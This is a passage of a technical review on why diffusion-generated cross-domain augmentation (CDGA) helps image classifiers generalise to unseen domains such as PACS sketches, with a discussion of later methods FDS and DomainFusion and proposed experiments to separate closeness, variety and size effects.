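Nearly all of the average improvement comes from cartoons. On sketches, the original example, adding generated sketches did not help, and accuracy was 0.6 points lower with one source held out and 0.5 lower under the oracle. These differences are within the margins of error, but if closeness to the target were the main cause, an extra 6,062 pictures in its style should have produced a visible gain. On the sketches in DomainNet, a single run gave 54.0% with CDGA and 52.8% with CDGA*.

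The closeness view could still explain the lack of gain on sketches, because generated sketches may not look much like the sketches in these benchmarks, as Yuan and colleagues observed for PACS. Generated cartoons may be a better match, since Office-Home's clipart domain also gained 6.0 points from the target description. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from near-duplicates. Describing the target raised the number of near-duplicates without raising accuracy on sketches, so either the number of near-duplicates does not measure the relevant kind of closeness or closeness was not what limited accuracy.

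Across PACS, Office-Home, VLCS and DomainNet, CDGA was less accurate than ERM on six of 18 targets under source validation. The changes ranged from −1.6 points on DomainNet's quick drawings to +11.4 on LabelMe, one of the photograph collections in VLCS. Some of the losses may be due to tuning, because CDGA had only one hyperparameter setting on DomainNet. Hemati and colleagues measured the shift only on PACS, where every target improved, so they did not test whether the shift stays the same or grows when CDGA lowers accuracy.

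### Flatter solutions

Another possible explanation for the gain is that CDGA finds flatter solutions. In the same paper, Hemati and colleagues measured sharpness, the largest rise in loss that a small change to the network's weights can cause, and found that both versions of CDGA gave flatter solutions than ERM. The CDGA models were also more accurate than the ERM models on sketches altered to fool the classifier. The journal version, *Beyond Loss Functions* (Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2024), reports these findings alongside the reduced shift.

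Sharpness has an advantage as an explanation because it can be computed on source data. But Geiping and colleagues found that ordinary random augmentation also produces flatter solutions, so flatness may simply accompany training on more varied images. Measuring sharpness after training on images generated within each domain would help test this. If those solutions were as flat as CDGA's, flatness would not depend on generating images between domains.

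### Later methods based on diffusion models

Some later papers criticise CDGA and propose alternatives whose designs bear on why it helps. Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues (2025), in *FDS*, object that CDGA needs text descriptions that standard benchmarks don't provide and that it generates too many images. They put the number at 5 million for PACS, but that is roughly the total for all of Hemati and colleagues' experiments, and more than 4 million of those images were for DomainNet. Redrawing all 9,991 PACS images in all four styles produces only about 40,000 images.

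FDS trains one diffusion model on all the source domains, using only class and domain names as prompts. To create a picture between two domains, it can blend their encoded prompts:

c = αc₁ + (1 − α)c₂.

The generator follows the first domain when α = 1, the second when α = 0, and an equal blend of the two when α = ½. A classifier trained on the real source data then labels the generated images. FDS keeps those it labels correctly but with the least certainty, on the assumption that they are both valid and unfamiliar. This selection needs no target data, and it favours difficulty and distance from the source rather than closeness to any particular target.

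Huang, Chen and colleagues report in *DomainFusion* that their method outperforms earlier diffusion-based methods, with over 97% fewer generated images than CDGA on DomainNet. The method combines the content of one generated image with the most distinctive style among several candidates. This suggests that the choice of images matters as well as their number. But the classifier also learns directly from the generator's internal representations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

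### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing results do not separate the effects of size, variety and closeness. To separate them, an experimenter could train on PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons, add 18,186 pictures (three per source image) in every condition, and keep the number of training steps the same. The experimenter should generate every added picture from a source image, with the same generator and settings, and choose the model using only real source images.

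| Three new pictures per source image | Prediction if closeness matters | Prediction if variety matters |
|---|---|---|
| All in the image's own style | Little gain on sketches | Some gain |
| One in each source style | A gain only if the mixture moves closer to sketches | A larger gain |
| All as sketches | The largest gain | Less gain than from mixed styles |
| One in each of three styles unlike sketches | No gain, or a loss | About as much gain as from the source styles |

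The styles in the last row might be stained glass, oil paint and neon light. The experimenter would have to check that pictures in these styles are further from real sketches than the source images are, and that people can still recognise the objects. If these pictures helped as much as generated sketches, closeness to real sketches would be a poor explanation for the gain. If every condition gave the same gain, the more likely cause would be the number of pictures, or generation itself.

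This test can be graded by varying the amount of noise added to the source image. At low noise, a photograph turned towards a sketch stays mostly a photograph, and at high noise it can become a sketch but may lose the object. If closeness matters, accuracy on sketches should rise as the measured distance falls, at least until the labels become unreliable. Moving images towards stained glass at the same noise levels would show how much of the effect comes from altering the images at all, and how much from moving them towards sketches.

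Isolating the influence of the generator's training data requires two generators trained on collections of the same size, one with sketches and one without. The domain classifiers that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built to remove drawings from web data would make this feasible. Both generators should redraw the source images in the source styles only. If the gain on sketches comes from what the generator learned about sketches, it should shrink with the generator trained without them. If the gain persists, and both generators' images are equally good and varied, earlier exposure to sketches is not necessary for it. Training a generator only on the source domains, as FDS does, is a less demanding approximation, but it rules out earlier exposure to sketches only if the generator starts from random weights.

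If the type of shift determines which methods help, the same procedure should work on PACS but do little on a dataset where the link between animal and background changes. If the procedure simply improves accuracy everywhere, its gain on sketches should match that of ordinary models whose accuracy on real, held-out source images rises by the same amount.

Finally, the experimenter should choose the distance measure before training. One reasonable choice is the error of a domain classifier on embeddings from a network unrelated to CLIP, computed from random subsets of equal size. Four targets are too few to test whether changes in that distance predict gains. The 18 targets already used for CDGA would be better, but a correlation across them would have to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the targets were independent. The six targets on which CDGA scored below ERM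 would be especially informative, because if the distance fell just as much on them, it would not explain the gains on the others.
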